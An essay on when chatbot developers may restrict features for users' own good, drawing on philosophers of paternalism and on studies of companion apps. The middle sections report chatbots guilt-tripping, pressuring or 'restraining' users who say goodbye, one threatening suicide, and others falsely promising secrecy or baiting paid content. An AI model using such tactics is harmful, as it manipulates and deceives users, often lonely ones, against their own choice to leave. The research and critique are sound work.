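# When AI developers may restrict chatbot features to protect users from themselves

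## What paternalism is, and when a company's product decision counts as paternalism

Paternalism means limiting or steering a person's choice, without that person's consent, for the person's own good. Philosophers have mostly written about paternalism by governments and doctors, such as a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets or a doctor's decision to keep a diagnosis from a patient. The same question now arises for companies that develop chatbots, which decide how human a chatbot sounds, whether it may play a lover, and whether users can keep a version they have grown attached to. Sometimes a company holds back a feature that adults want because it thinks the feature would be bad for them.

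Imagine that a company has designed a chatbot voice that sounds like a real person, laughs at the user's jokes and flirts a little. Most adults who try it like it. Some staff worry about emotional reliance, meaning that users will come to depend on the voice for comfort or company so much that it harms their lives or their other relationships. The company could release the voice as it is, or add a notice that no human is speaking. It could make a plainer voice the default and leave the flirtatious one in a settings menu, or it could drop the flirtatious voice altogether. The notice is a form of disclosure, which protects users by telling them something. The last two options are forms of design restriction, which means changing, limiting or removing the feature.

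Companies have this kind of control even after they release a product. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) compare chatbots with novels and video games, and point out that an AI company sets a chatbot's initial personality, can put some topics off limits, and can adjust the personality after release. They also retell the story of Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend, Leo. Ayrin said that Leo's effects on her life were real, but she did not believe that he was, so a notice that no human was speaking would have told her nothing new.

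### Dworkin's three conditions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on paternalism, gives a definition with three conditions. One party, X, acts paternalistically towards another, Y, by doing or omitting some act Z when:

1. Z, or its omission, interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X acts without Y's consent;
3. X acts only because X believes that this will improve Y's welfare, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

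Here X is the company, Y is an adult who would have enjoyed the flirtatious voice, and Z is the decision to drop it. Consent is the easiest condition to check. Dworkin distinguishes acting without someone's consent from acting against it, because a person may not know what someone else is doing to them. A user who never learns that the voice existed therefore hasn't consented to its absence. If a user turns on a setting that blocks flirting, however, they have consented, and the company is doing what they asked.

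Motive is harder, because of the word "only". A company rarely has a single reason for anything it does.

Dworkin calls interference the trickiest condition. Threats of force, lies, and withholding information that a person has a right to are clear cases. Other cases are harder. A father who doubts one child's sense with money leaves that child's share to a sibling, to spend in the first child's interest. A wife hides her sleeping pills so that her husband, who may be suicidal, cannot take them. It is unclear whether either of them has limited the other person's liberty, since both are withholding something of their own. A company that withholds its chatbot's voice is doing the same, so its product decision falls under the least settled part of the definition.

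Other definitions differ in what they cover. Seana Shiffrin's, which Nicolas Cornell quotes in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015), expressly includes omissions. For her, paternalism is at its core one person substituting their judgment for another's, on a matter that properly belongs to the other, because they think their own judgment is better. Bengtson and Midtgaard, in *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, use a standard definition in which the paternalist interferes, bypasses the other person's judgment, and does so for that person's good. Dworkin advises choosing an analysis that is useful for the problems at hand, and allows that doctors and legislatures may need different ones. For chatbots, the useful definition is a broad one that covers steering and omissions, because a default setting steers users and a missing feature is an omission. Under a definition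 this broad, calling a decision paternalistic leaves open whether it was wrong.

### Mill's bridge and the two senses of "soft"

The classic case against paternalism is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill's harm principle holds that people may compel a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Others may argue, plead and warn, but they may not compel the adult or punish someone who ignores the warning.

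Part of Mill's reasoning is that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can, so an outsider has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true but misapplied. This applies fairly well to companies. A firm that finds heavy use of a flirtatious voice can't tell from that alone whether a given heavy user is a widower who enjoys being teased or a student who has stopped seeing friends. The parallel is imperfect because, as Voinea and colleagues note, AI companies can monitor how people use their chatbots, which gives them a view into private life that the neighbours Mill had in mind never had.

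Mill allowed an apparent exception. If a person is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty is doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the water. But when harm is not certain, Mill thought only the person himself can judge whether the risk is worth running, so others should warn him and let him go. He exempted children, the delirious, and anyone in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents full use of their judgment.

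The flirtatious voice is a danger of this uncertain kind, so Mill's reasoning favours the notice over the ban. He reasons the same way about poisons. The law may require a warning label, since no buyer can wish not to know that the substance is poisonous. But requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase would go too far, because it would make legitimate use always expensive and sometimes impossible. Still, the word "absorption" could give a cautious company grounds for a restriction. Even Mill would not consider a warning enough if a voice could hold people in a state in which they no longer weigh what they are doing, though whether any voice does this is an empirical question.

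Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, built a theory on the bridge example in *Harm to Self* (1986). *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018), a handbook chapter that examines the theory critically, states his distinction in terms of voluntary choice. Soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are not sufficiently voluntary, or delays a choice long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism interferes with the informed, voluntary choice of a competent adult. To illustrate the difference, Dworkin supposes that the traveller speaks only Japanese and the bystander cannot explain the danger. A soft paternalist would stop the traveller to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist must let him pass. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes permissible to keep holding him.

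Most opponents of paternalism tolerate the soft kind, so whether they would object to a company's decision depends largely on which kind it is. Withholding the voice from someone who thinks they are talking to a human looks soft. Withholding it from someone in Ayrin's position, who knows Leo is a chatbot and wants him anyway, looks hard, unless something else has undermined the choice. Feinberg thought that strong passions and moods could do so, but it is difficult to say how much they must affect a choice before it stops counting as voluntary.

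Cass Sunstein's *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism* (2013) uses "soft" and "hard" differently from Feinberg, to contrast gentle and forceful means. For Sunstein, paternalism is soft when it imposes small costs, or no material costs, on the person choosing, and hard when the costs are large. A fuel-economy label on a car is soft, while a compulsory fuel-economy standard is hard. The same decision can be soft in one sense and hard in the other. Suppose the company permanently removes the voice for users who have mistaken it for a person. This is towards the hard end of Sunstein's scale because the cost to those users is high, but it is soft in Feinberg's sense because their choice rested on a mistake. Now suppose the company keeps the voice but makes a plain one the default, hoping to steer clear-headed adults away from flirting. This is soft in Sunstein's sense, but in Feinberg's sense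 it is hard, if it counts as interference at all, because it targets a voluntary choice. Calling Sunstein's gentle kind by its other name, libertarian paternalism, leaves "soft" free for Feinberg's meaning.

### Nudges, manipulation and consent

Libertarian paternalists mostly rely on nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the modern use of "nudge" to mean any feature of how options are arranged that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing its economic cost. Their stock example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. A chatbot's plain default voice is a nudge if users can switch to the flirtatious one in two taps. If they have to send a letter to customer support, the company is obstructing their choice rather than nudging them.

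Manipulation works on a person's judgment rather than on the options available to them. An earlier version of the encyclopedia entry, first published in 2002, gives the intuitive idea that a manipulator distorts how someone reaches decisions, forms preferences or selects goals. Deception and playing on people's emotions or weaknesses of character usually count as manipulation, but open coercion usually does not. Philosophers dispute the exact boundary, and critics of nudging argue that some nudges are manipulative.

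If the voice's flirting would keep people talking by exploiting their loneliness, a company that leaves it out is declining to wrong its users, not protecting them from their own choices. The company can justify that decision without a theory of paternalism.

Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives freely, understanding what they are agreeing to. The idea is most familiar from medicine, where the doctor diagnoses the problem and explains the possible treatments, and the patient chooses among them. A chatbot user who ticks a box below forty pages of terms has given some kind of permission, but it is hardly informed.

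### Does a firm that declines to sell interfere with anyone?

A company accused of paternalism can reply that it made and owns the chatbot's voice and has chosen not to sell it. On this view, nobody has taken anything from the user.

Mill's arguments can be used to support that defence. He thought we may avoid people whose conduct we consider foolish, as long as we do not parade the avoidance. He also thought sellers should be perfectly free, provided buyers are equally free to buy elsewhere. A state that bans the sale of a drug to keep it from people interferes with the buyer's liberty, but a single shop's refusal to stock the drug is not a ban.

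Mill, however, explicitly defended free trade on different grounds from individual liberty. He thought it the best way to secure cheap and good products, provided buyers could go elsewhere. On this account, the seller's freedom is not a personal right like the freedom to choose one's friends, and the argument for it is much weaker when buyers have no alternative.

Several writers also describe refusals to supply something as paternalistic. James Ebejer and Michael Morden, in *Paternalism in the Marketplace* (1988), describe a merchant who refused to sell tropical fish to a customer because she thought he changed his tank water too rarely. They say she infringed his liberty for his own good, and presumably also for the good of the fish. Cornell imagines a host who serves no dessert, which seems quite paternalistic if the host thinks the guests are getting fat, but unobjectionable if the host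 is saving money. George Tsai, in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* (2018), gives the example of a friend who refuses to drive a smoker to the corner shop for cigarettes.

These refusals share the attitude of someone who has decided to know better, but most of them involve little loss of liberty. The guests have no claim on a dessert, and the smoker can walk. The refusals are hard to classify under Shiffrin's definition, which requires that the matter belong to the other person's own sphere of control. The customer decides whether to keep fish, but whether this merchant sells him any is partly her decision. A firm that never offers a flirtatious voice, in a market where others do, is in the fish merchant's position. Its motive may be paternalistic, but it interferes with its users very little.

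A company's decision not to sell a feature restricts people more when they can't get it elsewhere. Sunstein reports a familiar view that paternalism by private firms, such as an employer or a credit card company, may be acceptable because people in a free market can leave a firm that treats them badly. But he grants in a note that private paternalism can be coercive, as when an employer threatens to dismiss a worker over a problem of self-control that affects nobody else. The freedom to resign doesn't help the worker much if jobs are scarce. Similarly, if only one company can make a convincing voice, or if every company able to make one adopts the same rule, a decision not to sell it starts to work like a prohibition, even if no single firm intended that.

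Dependence can have the same effect even when many companies offer chatbots. In Voinea and colleagues' account, a user and a chatbot build up a fictional character together over many conversations, as Ayrin did by describing Leo's personality and telling him about her life. A rival's product may be just as good, but it would not be Leo. Taking a feature away from people who have arranged part of their lives around it is therefore a different act from never offering it. Mill, writing about marriage and similar ties, argued that someone who by promise or by conduct has encouraged another to "stake any part of his plan of life" on their continuing to act in a certain way takes on new moral obligations. Stronger considerations may override those obligations, but it is wrong to ignore them. A company's tie to its customers is weaker than a marriage, but a company that has marketed a chatbot as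 a companion has encouraged this kind of reliance.

Ebejer and Morden place a seller's duty to a less informed buyer between "let the buyer beware" and outright paternalism. They think "let the buyer beware" was fair enough among horse traders who all knew the rules. In their example, a car owner asks a mechanic for a new muffler and exhaust pipes for $90, but the mechanic finds that a $20 tail pipe would cure the noise. He could do the work as ordered, or refuse to do more than the $20 job. They recommend that he instead explain the situation and let the owner decide. She may still want the $90 job, perhaps because she is rich or wants to be certain that the exhaust will need no more work soon. Ebejer and Morden call this duty to explain "limited paternalism" and say the only liberty it takes away is the freedom to be ignorant.

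The name is unfortunate, since telling customers the truth hardly counts as paternalism by Dworkin's definition. As a standard for chatbot companies, it favours disclosing what the voice is and what is known about its effects, then letting adults choose. Its weakness is that a seller who has explained everything, but still expects the sale to do serious harm, may feel absolved, and it is not obvious that he is. *Limited Paternalism and the Salesperson* (1993), a reply in the same journal, bases the seller's duty on the principle of doing no harm rather than on superior knowledge, and derives the details from the client's dependence and trust. This matters for companion chatbots, which people use for a continuing friendly, romantic or supportive relationship. If duties grow with dependence, the company owes most to the users who rely on the chatbot most. That could mean removing a feature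 that feeds their reliance, or not removing it abruptly.

Closeness doesn't give a company the latitude that people give their friends. Tsai argues that closeness can make paternalism less objectionable, because intimates have a shared history, know each other well and are vulnerable to each other. Bengtson and Midtgaard reject this. They point out that therapists and paramedics also have strong reasons to look after people, and that an intimate may have a stronger duty to respect the other's autonomy as well as a stronger duty to help. Even if Tsai is right, the argument doesn't extend to the company, because a user may feel close to Leo, but the people who set Leo's rules are strangers to that user.

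### Whose good the restriction serves

Suppose the company drops the voice. Its managers may have worried that it would harm lonely users, which is a paternalistic reason. They may have heard complaints from heavy users' spouses, which is a reason about third parties. They may have wanted to avoid lawsuits or bad press. Or they may find flirting with a machine degrading, whether or not it hurts anyone. When a state acts on this last kind of reason, Dworkin calls it legal moralism and distinguishes it from paternalism.

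Third-party reasons need limits, because almost any private habit affects somebody. Mill required definite damage, or a definite risk of damage, to some person or to the public, or the breach of a specific duty. If a man's drinking leaves him unable to support his family, Mill would blame him for wronging his family, not for drinking. By this test, a user who neglects a child for a chatbot has harmed someone, but a user whose habits only sadden the neighbours has not.

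Real decisions mix these motives. Read strictly, Dworkin's condition that X act *only* for Y's good would mean that no mixed decision counts as paternalism. That seems too lenient, because a company could avoid the charge by also citing a legal reason. It makes more sense to ask how much each reason influenced the decision. If the company would have dropped the voice even without legal risk, concern for users was enough to produce the decision, and the decision needs defending as paternalism. If legal risk alone explains the decision, the stated concern for users' well-being played no part in it.

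Cornell argues that paternalism is wrong in the way an insult is, because it implies that the other person cannot judge well for themselves. On his view, neither the coercion nor the intention behind it makes it wrong. If so, a company that says it dropped a feature for users' well-being insults them even if it actually did so for fear of lawsuits. Tsai finds this account more convincing between individuals than in large institutions. He thinks people who dislike a general rule mostly resent losing control over something they care about. A company's policy for all its users resembles such a rule, but restricting one user after finding signs of loneliness in their chats is much more personal and more likely to feel insulting.

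When a government orders a company to restrict a feature, it interferes with the company to protect the users. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism and compares it to banning the manufacture of cigarettes. The manufacturers might not smoke themselves, and they do cause harm, but the smokers have accepted that harm, so the justification for the ban is still paternalistic.

### A good result and a right to impose it

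If a careful trial showed that people were less lonely after the company dropped the flirtatious voice, that would show the restriction was beneficial, but not that it was legitimate, meaning that the company was entitled to impose it. Dworkin finds it very implausible that anybody may do something to a person just because it is good for that person and harms no one else. That view leaves out the means used and the difference between doing good at a person's request and imposing it on them.

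Gentleness does not make a restriction legitimate either. Cornell compares two husbands of an overworked woman. One has her Friday meetings rescheduled without asking and makes her go sailing for the weekend, which she loves. The other never forces anything, but he hides her BlackBerry where she is likely to forget it, rearranges the home office to make it less pleasant to work in, and is slow to pass on messages. The second husband is easier to resist, yet Cornell finds him more objectionable. The example draws on details of a marriage that no company shares with its users, and part of the discomfort surely comes from the hiding. Still, it shows that the number of options left open is a poor way to judge a restriction.

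Legitimate measures, such as a truthful and respectful notice, may also fail to help. Sunstein cites a study of smokers who did not underestimate the risks to smokers in general, yet each thought their own risk was lower than the average smoker's. Chatbot users could likewise accept a warning that people can become emotionally reliant on chatbots, yet think it less likely to happen to them.

Whoever wants to interfere with competent adults bears the burden of proof. To meet it, a company, or a government acting through a company, has to answer five questions.

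1. Is the decision paternalistic? This turns on whether it limits or steers users without their consent, how easily they can go elsewhere, and whether their own good was the reason. A feature dropped for its cost raises no question of paternalism.

2. Is the choice that it limits voluntary? A user who mistakes the voice for a person, or whose judgment someone has manipulated, can be helped on Feinberg's terms. To overrule one who understands and still wants it takes an argument for hard paternalism.

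3. How good is the evidence of harm? Mill's bystander knew that the bridge was unsafe. A company may have only a correlation between heavy use and loneliness, which fits a chatbot that makes people lonely and equally fits lonely people seeking out a chatbot.

4. Would a milder measure do? If a notice or a default would prevent most of the harm, removal takes something from every user for little extra protection. Mill made this complaint about limiting the number of beer houses, which inconveniences everybody because some would drink too much.

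5. Who decides, and what right of appeal does the user have? Mill's strongest argument against interference in private conduct was that outsiders are likely to interfere wrongly, and in the wrong place. Someone will be the wrong person to protect, and unless that user can make their case to somebody with the power to reverse the decision, the mistake will stand.

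## Companion apps that try to stop users saying goodbye

A company needs no theory of paternalism to justify no longer wronging its users. Companion apps provide a test of that idea because researchers have closely studied what the apps do when a user tries to leave. Julian De Freitas, who teaches marketing at Harvard Business School, and two colleagues released the main study in 2025. They first found that nearly a quarter of users on three companion apps typed a farewell, as they would to a person, although they could have just closed the app. The company then knows that the user is leaving while the chatbot can still reply.

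### What the chatbots replied

De Freitas and colleagues tested six apps, with 200 conversations on each. They let the chatbot reply to four messages and then sent a goodbye from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now." Two people independently sorted the replies to the goodbyes. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of these replies contained at least one tactic that the coders counted as emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for mental wellness and produced no such replies.

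The conversations were short, and on Replika the researchers opened a new profile for each one, so the tactics don't depend on a long relationship. But the audit can't show how the apps treat someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year.

The table lists the six tactics. The shares add up to more than 100% because one reply could combine several tactics. The last two columns come from an experiment that followed the audit.

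| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Seconds spent after the goodbye | Messages sent after the goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral goodbye) | Wishes the user a peaceful day | – | 16 | 0.2 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 | 0.9 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 | 1.5 |
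| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 3.6 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 13% | 63 | 1.6 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on as if the user had not spoken | 3% | not tested | not tested |

In the experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell, and Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics, chosen at random. Participants could then press a prominent button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. All five tactics kept people chatting longer and got them to write more than the neutral goodbye did.

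The most effective tactic was the fear-of-missing-out message, which hints that the user will miss something by leaving. De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative farewells raised engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is large mainly because people who got a neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing afterwards. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added about 80 seconds and three or four messages. This is a small imposition on one evening, but nobody has yet measured the cumulative effect over months of use.

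### Curiosity and anger

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained Jessie's reply had made them feel. The researchers estimated which feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity explained the effect of the fear-of-missing-out message. Anger contributed to the effect of every tactic, but it raised the number of messages and words without raising the time spent, which suggests that people stayed just long enough to object. Psychologists call this reactance, the urge to push back against a threat to one's freedom. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect.

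The transcripts are consistent with this. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote at least one more message after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% answered politely, and some kept comforting Jessie while trying to leave. The arm-grabbing message drew replies such as "Are you threatening me?"

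Another experiment with 1,160 people compared the fear-of-missing-out message with a neutral goodbye, after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The message worked equally well after short and long chats. It raised curiosity by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale and did not change enjoyment.

Because the messages were assigned at random, these experiments give good evidence that the tactics made people stay. The evidence about why they stayed is weaker, because people reported their feelings afterwards and those who felt curious also tended to report enjoyment. The finding on guilt may not apply to real companion apps at all, since few people feel they owe much to an unfamiliar chatbot after fifteen minutes.

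Longer relationships may well be different. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had dated a chatbot between the ages of 18 and about 25. One had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her wonder whether she should. Another told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she meant it. A third tried to break up with a jealous character, which replied that it would kill itself if she left. She said this scared her even though she knew it wasn't a real person. The interviews can't show how common such experiences are, because there were so few participants and some had already posted about their experiences online. But they do suggest that guilt affects people more strongly when they are attached.

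Competition alone probably won't remove the tactic that keeps people longest, the fear-of-missing-out message, because it is also one of the least likely to drive customers away. In a last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a short exchange from an invented app and asked whether they would stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the arm-grabbing message scored 74 and the plea of neglect 70, against 46 for a neutral goodbye. The fear-of-missing-out message scored 43, no worse than the neutral one.

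### Is a guilt trip in plain view manipulation?

The coders called all six tactics manipulative. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, however, and the tactics do not all fit the same account.

*Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person makes decisions. Concealment matters because people who can see what someone is doing to them can take it into account.

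The fear-of-missing-out message fits this account, because users may not notice that the "one more thing" is bait. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. But in his own data, people who read the invented exchange rated this message as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. They were judging somebody else's conversation, though, and manipulation is easier to spot when one isn't curious about what is being offered. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), an announcement for a webinar on the research, adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people in the chat when they perceive an intention to manipulate them, which is what one would expect if the tactic depends on staying hidden.

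"Please don't leave, I need you!" is harder to explain as hidden influence, because its purpose is obvious. A defender of the hidden-influence account could reply that the plea still conceals the fact that nobody needs the user. But most users already know this. Michal Luria, who studies chatbot design at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, told Karpas that very few people fail to realise they are talking to an AI. The defender could then say that the social reflex that makes people answer a plea, even from a machine, stays hidden. But hardly anyone understands the reflexes behind an ordinary compliment either, so nearly all influence would count as hidden. The angry participants are also a problem for the account, because they saw exactly what Jessie was doing and still stayed to complain about it.

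In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), Sunstein counts influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection, even if it is not secret. A guilt trip qualifies because it makes the user feel bad about leaving without giving them a reason to stay. But it is hard to say how much reflection is sufficient. A cheerful "Bye, that was fun!" does not prompt much either, and a guilt trip might lead a kind person to reflect quite carefully on whether to stay with someone who seems upset.

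Robert Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), explains the guilt trip best. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings, such as believing what is true and feeling what fits the situation. A manipulator tries to move someone's levers away from those settings. The ideals that count are the manipulator's own, so a person who sincerely passes on a mistake is not manipulating anyone. A product manager who approves the line about needing the user fits this account, because she wants customers to feel guilty about closing the app even though she considers that guilt unwarranted and would not feel it herself.

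By the same test, "one more thing" is innocent if the chatbot goes on to remind the user of a dentist's appointment. Noggle's account also covers failed attempts, so appeals to guilt can count as manipulation even though they had no measurable effect on Jessie's visitors. An awkward consequence of the account is that a founder who sincerely believed her chatbot suffered when people left would not be manipulating them, though her customers would feel the same pressure.

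All of this assumes that somebody intended the replies, but De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether they come from developers' instructions, from training that rewards engagement, or as a side effect that nobody planned. Researchers who study dark patterns, meaning designs that benefit a company at its users' expense, often define these without requiring intent, as *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) does. Such a definition is sensible for an audit, because outsiders can see an app's behaviour but not its maker's motives. Knowledge matters more when assigning blame, because a company that has learned what its chatbot tells departing users and has left it in place can no longer call the behaviour an accident.

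### Whom a ban would protect, and from what

If a regulator bans such replies, as China has done by forbidding companion services to obstruct a user's exit, users lose no options, since they can still stay as long as they like. The ban restricts the developer to stop it from wronging users, which Mill's harm principle allows. Few people would call a rule against shop assistants standing in the doorway paternalism towards shoppers. A company that removes the tactics from its own app isn't being paternalistic either. Chen and Hiniker's first recommendation to developers is to let people leave.

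This argument works only if users have not asked for the protests, and some seem to have. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) analysed descriptions of chatbots on Character.AI and found that 18% of the popular ones included an unhealthy attachment, often to the user. One description promised a character who was "possessive, bordering on obsession". Linky, one of the five companion apps that Rauh and colleagues examined, has a category called "Yandere", a term from Japanese popular culture for a character whose love turns obsessive or violent. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that users may choose insecure, controlling characters, perhaps because they admire similar ones in fiction. Designers then have to weigh users' well-being against their freedom to choose.

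The objection also applies to the audit. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Some of these may have been clingy because people like clingy characters, in which case part of the 37.4% is melodrama that users had sought out. The published figures do not separate that part from the rest.

If an adult knowingly chooses a jealous vampire character who begs her not to go, banning the vampire's speech looks like what Dworkin calls impure paternalism, since she has accepted the risk. The ban would need to be defended as paternalism, with evidence of harm. But she can accept a dramatic character without agreeing to be kept from leaving, just as people who go to a horror film want to be frightened but still expect to be able to walk out. An app could let the vampire plead within the story, provided the user had turned this on and a plain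 command outside the story ended the session without argument. Deleting the account or cancelling a subscription should never be part of the story.

The choice also has to be informed. In Chen and Hiniker's study, another user had created the character that threatened suicide, modelling him on a mentally ill character in a book the participant did not know. He seemed like a gentleman at first. She never agreed to the possessiveness, and she wanted to leave when it appeared. For users like her, and for anyone who downloaded a friendly companion that then pleaded with them not to go, the ban protects the decision they have already made to leave.

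### Break prompts and other protective nudges

Developers also try to get users to stop chatting. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes interrupts a long session with a pop-up that suggests a break. A critic may ask why this pressure to leave isn't manipulative if pressure to stay is.

In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein defend nudging in general on the ground that nobody can present options neutrally. A chatbot, for example, influences a user three hours into a conversation whether it suggests a break or carries on as before. Designers should therefore, they argue, choose an arrangement that makes people better off by their own standards and leaves them free to decline.

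Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch reply, in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), that deliberate steering differs from unavoidable influence. When a planner exploits a flaw in people's decision-making, they are still free to choose, but they lose some control because their choice reflects the planner's tactics as well as their own judgment of the options. Hausman and Welch do not object to giving people information or reasons, so their objection applies to some nudges much more than to others. It applies to a default that works because people can't be bothered to change it, but not to a message that says "You've been chatting for a while. Is this a good time for a break?", which invites people to think about whether to continue.

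Thaler and Sunstein propose a safeguard called the publicity principle, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. A government should not adopt a policy that it could not or would not defend openly to its citizens, and Thaler and Sunstein apply the same test to companies. OpenAI could announce its break prompt without embarrassment, but it is hard to imagine a company announcing that its chatbot makes lonely people feel guilty about going to bed. The test is useful but lenient, because an organisation may be willing to defend a trick in public if it thinks the cause is good.

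Experiments mostly suggest that nudges can pass the publicity test in practice, because they still work when people know about them. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in hypothetical instructions for their medical care at the end of life, with one option already selected. Telling people about this default did not remove its effect. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found the same with a default contribution to climate protection, even when they explained its purpose.

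These results answer the charge that defaults depend on secrecy. They are less reassuring about autonomy, because if a default moves people just as much after they learn about it, knowing about it has not helped them resist. Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar found in *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016) that disclosure alone did little to weaken defaults, while prompting people to spell out their own preferences did more. This favours a chatbot prompt that asks what the user wants to do over one that only discloses that it is a nudge. The evidence on reminders bears on the separate question of whether such interruptions help anyone.

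A protective purpose does not make every method acceptable. A companion app could be programmed to say, "I'll be so hurt if you stay up late again." This might help the user sleep better, but it would be paternalistic, and it would also be manipulative because the developer would be making the user feel guilty about a machine's feelings, just as with the plea to stay.

Small design details can also undermine a prompt's stated aim. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, criticises the layout of ChatGPT's break prompt. The option to keep chatting is a large black button, while the alternative is small, plain text reading "This was helpful", which sounds more like feedback on the pop-up than a way to leave. Two equally prominent buttons, one labelled "End chat", would fix this without restricting anyone's freedom.

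### Which other features are manipulative

Joshi and colleagues compiled 37 dark patterns that could appear in chatbots, under five headings: exploiting data and memory, misleading information, reduced autonomy, false emotional connection, and coercive ways of making money. They started from hundreds of patterns that earlier researchers had found in websites, games and other technology, kept those that applied to chatbots, and looked for examples. They list patterns to watch for but don't measure how often each occurs. A few patterns are still hypothetical. For instance, the report contains no evidence that any company times its sales pitches to moments when a user is vulnerable.

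According to the paper, many of the patterns can be harmless, or even welcome, with the right safeguards. It names three that developers should avoid entirely: playing on users' emotions, targeting users when they are vulnerable, and sneaking in purchases. Making users feel guilty for saying goodbye falls under the first.

Several of their other examples also look manipulative on any of the three accounts. When the researchers told Meta's chatbot that they had a secret, it replied "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although company staff and contractors may read users' chats. Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that turned out to require a paid subscription. Both encourage a false belief that serves the company, and the second also uses the "one more thing" tactic to sell a subscription. Similarly, one of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that her companion would start a quarrel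 and block her, and that making up with him used up her free messages, so she had to pay.

Other entries apply the label very broadly. Joshi and colleagues give a dark-pattern name to the way ChatGPT and Claude asked for room measurements after a question about furniture. A furniture seller would ask the same thing, and the user can decline. Login streaks, cute avatars and characters who claim to have watched a film are intermediate cases. They can keep people on an app longer than they meant to stay, but users can recognize what these features are doing, and many enjoy them. Letting users turn them off seems a proportionate response.

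Rauh and colleagues recorded 276 dark patterns across five companion apps in November 2025. They disagreed mostly about when ordinary marketing becomes manipulative, and had little trouble judging how the apps responded to goodbyes. When they told each chatbot that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the chatbots replied with sadness or asked for an explanation. Nomi's chatbot wrote, "Wait, please don't go!" The researchers tried this only once per app, so the result supports the larger audit but adds little to it.

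Luria would go further than banning particular tactics. In *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* (2025), she argues that chatbots should be less human-like by default, since people respond socially to a human manner even when they know they are talking to a machine. She suggests that a companion could be supportive without claiming to have felt what the user feels. If users can change this default, it is a nudge that a company could defend in public. Removing the human manner for everyone would also take it from adults who understand what they are talking to and enjoy it. Preventing manipulation could not justify that, because a chatbot can be warm without exploiting anybody, so the company would have to show that the warmth itself does harm.

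## A trial of chatbots tuned to seek a relationship

Researchers can test whether warmth itself does harm by randomly assigning people to a warm or a cold chatbot, instead of studying people who have already chosen one. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial with 3,534 adults in the UK.

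### A dial for warmth

Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta that anyone can download and modify. A language model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers changed the model's replies by adding another list, called a steering vector, to these numbers. They trained the vector on thousands of pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. Adding the vector made the chatbot joke, express emotions, claim to have had experiences and show an interest in the user, while subtracting it made the chatbot formal and impersonal.

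The vector is adjustable, and the trials used five settings: -1, -0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1, where 0 is the unmodified model, -1 avoids a relationship most and +1 seeks one most. Users can't easily get a steered chatbot to change its style. The researchers simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, for instance by telling the chatbot to act more like a tool. Strongly steered chatbots shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for chatbots that were only following written instructions about their style.

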